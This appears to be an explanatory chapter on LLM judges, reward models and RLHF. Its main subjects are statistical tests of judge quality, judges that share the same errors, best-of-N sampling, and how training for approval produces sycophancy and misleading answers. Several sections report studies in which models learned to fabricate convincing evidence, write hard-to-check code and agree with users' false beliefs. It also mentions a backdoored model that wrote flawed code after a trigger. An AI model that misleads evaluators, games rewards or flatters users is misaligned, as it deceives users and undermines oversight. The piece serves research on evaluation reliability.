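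Comparisons with a consensus can also mislead. Suppose three people and a model are each 80% accurate on a two-option task and all err independently. Two people agree with each other 68% of the time, while the model agrees with the majority vote of the three people 74% of the time. The model looks better than a person only because the majority vote has fewer random errors than an individual's answers. Each person agrees with the same majority vote 84% of the time, because their own vote helps decide it, so by that comparison the model looks worse than a person.

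### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed their alternative annotator test to make this comparison fairly. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person better matches the others, so no annotator is scored against their own labels.

On each item, the model gets a point if it matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the person left out does. The person gets a point if they match at least as well as the model, so both get one when they tie. Write M for the share of items on which the model gets a point and P for the person's share. Because a model is cheaper than a person, the test allows it to be slightly worse, by a margin ε that the researcher chooses. The model beats that person if a statistical test shows that

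M > P − ε.

The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for making several related comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. To compare models, Calderon and colleagues average M over all annotators.

They tried the test with six language models on ten datasets, and commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, passed on eight of them. Unlike a kappa score, the test gives a pass-or-fail result and accounts for sampling error. Zhou and colleagues could not have used it because they had only two annotators.

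The test still measures how well a model matches people. Calderon and colleagues explicitly assume that correct answers are unavailable and use the annotators' collective answers to approximate them. With three graders like those in the table, the perfect judge gets a point on 89.9% of items and a person on 92.7%, because the person wins on every item with the common mistake. The judge that makes the common mistake gets a point on 99.9%. The test ranks it above the perfect judge, which passes only if ε is large enough to cover its deficit of nearly 3 points. Passing is a good reason to let a model replace one of these annotators, but it isn't evidence that the model, or the group it joins, is right.

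### Judges that make the same mistakes

Breaking down a judge's errors by type can reveal problems that don't show up in overall agreement. Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturalRiddles*, tested language models on riddles from 61 communities. They had native speakers grade many of the answers and two LLM judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, grade most of the rest. On 4,018 answers that two people had graded, kappa for whether an answer was correct was 0.80 between the people and 0.79 to 0.81 between a judge and a person, so by the usual standard both judges are as good as a human grader.

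But the two judges share about two-thirds of their errors. Each judge rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the recorded one, compared with about 5% of the answers that people had simply marked correct. The judges were also lenient towards the strongest models, with both accepting 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Agreement with people varied widely between communities, from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. These uneven errors could distort a comparison between models or communities even though each judge's overall agreement with people is high.

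Some of the trouble arises because the recorded answer was often only one of several valid ones. Counting only exact matches would have missed about 47% of the responses that Nguyen and colleagues scored as correct. Native speakers could recognise other valid answers from their own knowledge, but the judges rejected them more often.

Nguyen and colleagues accept a score only when both judges give it. This is a sensible way to filter out difficult answers, because people disagreed about correctness on 27% of the answers on which the judges disagreed, compared with about 3% of those on which the judges agreed. But it can't remove errors that the judges share. Suppose each judge is wrong on 9% of answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.8% of answers, but if they share two-thirds of their errors, both are wrong on 6%. On a yes-or-no grade, two wrong judges always give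 the same score, so all of these errors would pass the filter.

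## When models are trained for human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two outputs people will prefer, then train a language model to produce outputs the reward model scores highly. In the experiments described so far, researchers counted errors on a fixed set of items. In RLHF, the language model writes the items, and training pushes it towards whatever scores well, including outputs the reward model misjudges.

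### Searching for high scores

Suppose a language model answers questions correctly 59% of the time, gives an obviously wrong answer 40% of the time, and in the remaining 1% of cases gives a wrong answer with a very persuasive argument, which people accept. A reward model trained on people's judgements scores correct answers above obviously wrong ones, but persuasive wrong answers highest of all. On ordinary outputs, the reward model agrees with people 100% of the time and is right 99% of the time. Its agreement with people is only one percentage point higher than its accuracy, even though it repeats every human error.

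Developers can use the reward model for best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The kept answer is persuasive but wrong whenever at least one of the N answers is, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

| Answers generated (N) | Kept answer is correct | Obviously wrong | Persuasive but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 40.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
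| 16 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0.0% | 63.4% |

A little selection helps a lot because it removes the obviously wrong answers. With more selection, persuasive wrong answers become more common among those chosen. The reward model is the same in every row, so developers can't tell from its error rate on ordinary outputs how it will perform once another model optimises against it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training has a similar effect. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If β is 1 and one answer scores 6 points higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 400. Under weak optimisation,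 a type of answer becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the other answers. Under strong optimisation, a type with a lower average can still become more common if a few of its answers have extremely high rewards. The size of the change also depends on the starting model, because training has little to amplify if the model almost never gives a certain type of wrong answer.

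### The approval formula

People often evaluate these models by judging whether each output is correct. The share of outputs they accept is the approval rate:

approval = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Here a is the model's accuracy, t is the share of right answers people accept, and f is the share of wrong answers they accept.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%. After training, the model is still right half the time, but people now accept 85% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate rises to 72.5%, and 10 of the 12.5 added percentage points come from wrong answers.

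The same rise could have come from real improvement. If people had kept accepting 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, approval would have reached 72.5% when accuracy reached about 81%. Approval alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has become much more accurate or only more convincing.

The false acceptance rate f resembles the share of a model's errors that its annotators also make. But annotators normally label an item without seeing the model's answer. These evaluators read the answer first, often with an argument for it, so the model can cause human errors as well as copy them.

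### Convincing people of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured approval and correctness separately on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the second, a model wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems, with an average of 34 tests per problem to check the solution.

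For the passages, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, Llama 2, against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

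The 35 people who judged the arguments had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The ten computer science or electronic engineering students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run them. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
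|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness did not improve much in any of the three settings, and it fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases don't come from a change in which questions it missed.

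Evaluators can err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. If the Chatbot Arena changes in approval, evaluator error and correctness all describe the same outputs, the share of outputs that were wrong but accepted rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval.

Evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on both models' arguments and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). The trained model made up more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, such as authoritative-looking statistics. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed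 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easier to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This training is similar to retraining a classifier on correct labels, and the results suggest that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" concluded that standard RLHF can teach models to mislead people even when developers don't intend it. In earlier experiments, researchers had deliberately induced misleading behaviour through prompts, training data or rewards. One such model was trained to write flawed code after a trigger. A probe that detected this behaviour almost perfectly did little better than chance on the models trained with standard RLHF.

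### The re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published with the ICLR 2026 conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the training was far from standard. They found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the language model, and gave the reward models none of the passage. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened text was enough to answer the question, and found that it was not for about 86% to 88% of the examples.

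Under these conditions the language model usually couldn't work out the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, but the language model could still raise its score by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time regardless of the question.

The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. The code truncated about 35% of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to check.

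They then re-ran the setting with the Chatbot Arena reward, using Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They gave both models the full passage and had the language model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again and kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the full passages. The cause of the original fall in accuracy is less clear, because they did not test the new model and new prompts separately. The fall was also only about two points, and its absence does not show that the model had stopped becoming more persuasive.

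The re-examination undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the effect. It doesn't overturn the human results, because evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the models they saw. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain models in the other two settings. They also accept that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. They think this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, which they distinguish from annotators' judgements.

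The false acceptance rate in the corrected experiment is therefore unknown. If it rose from 40% to 60% while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, wrong answers that people accept would fall from 20.4% to 16.8% of all outputs, because the model would make fewer mistakes. But each remaining mistake would be more likely to fool someone. A full replication would have to measure both accuracy and the false acceptance rate, since they can rise together.

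The original researchers replied that they had deliberately built flaws into the reward models to imitate weak human supervision, but had never prompted the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for doing so. They argued that truncation is common among developers who can't afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long document either.

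This is a reasonable defence of using a reward model with limited information, although the study's evaluators did have the passages. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the language model. A model that can't find the answer can gain little except by persuasion. The passage experiments therefore don't show that a model would choose persuasion when it could also earn approval by being right.

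### Agreeing with the user

A model can also gain approval by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Researchers call this sycophancy, though some use the word more broadly for any unwanted attempt to win approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants. For example, when users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

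To find out whether human preferences contributed, the study used 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's choices. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model based on these features correctly predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to choose more truthful responses.

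Sharma and colleagues then optimised responses against the preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also gave the same preference model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Best-of-N sampling with this version produced more truthful responses than with the ordinary version, so the ordinary version had not selected truthful responses that were available. In a separate test, both people and preference models usually chose responses that corrected a user's misconception, but they sometimes chose a well-written response that confirmed it.

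Agreeing with a user is a mistake only if the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates valid claims from invalid ones in three datasets of human preferences. An LLM judge scored how strongly each response agreed with the user. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

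| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF involves claims that deserve agreement, which weakens the conclusion that people simply reward flattery. Chatbot Arena's users, however, strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even appropriate preferences could be a problem, because a model rewarded for agreeing with users when they're right may learn to agree with them even when they're wrong.

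Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement when the user is wrong. For each question containing a false belief, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Optimisation can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions even while making it more truthful on most.

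They suggest that the problem may be worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because the rater is then more likely to share the question's misconception. They haven't tested this. Chatbot Arena works this way, so its figure for invalid moral claims fits the idea, but the three datasets differ in many other respects.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making sycophancy more common than in the starting model. Developers would apply the penalty only when the user's belief is false, so they would need to know which beliefs are false.

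Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an LLM judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the models whose judge emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values likely to cause the problem, so the experiment tested only whether it could arise. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

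### Scoring preference and correctness separately

Some benchmarks now give reward models one score for predicting human preferences and another for recognising correct answers. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, report both scores from a benchmark called PPE:

| Reward model | Human preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 59.6 | 60.0 |
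| Starling-RM-34B | 62.8 | 60.3 |

The earlier formula for agreement minus accuracy applies only when both rates come from the same items. PPE uses different questions for the two scores, so a difference of two points between the columns may only mean that one set of questions is harder. The columns therefore don't show whether Starling has learned more human errors than Eurus. To measure shared errors, researchers would need pairs of answers for which they know both which one is correct and which one people preferred.

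The preference score is also hard to interpret when people disagree. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's preference data. When annotators disagree this often, a reward model can't reliably predict individual choices, even if it has learned everything predictable about them.

Some of these choices may not reflect a stable preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without a settled opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording of the question. In an analysis of two datasets, they found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency would mostly average out, so the removed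 annotators must have been biased in a particular direction. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings could learn that bias, and learning it would improve a preference score based on the same annotators.

Even a test with both kinds of label on the same answers would show only how the reward model scores those answers. The reward model in the best-of-N example would pass such a test on ordinary answers. Developers would therefore have to repeat the test on outputs from the optimised model, with correct labels from people who have enough time and information not to be persuaded by the same arguments.
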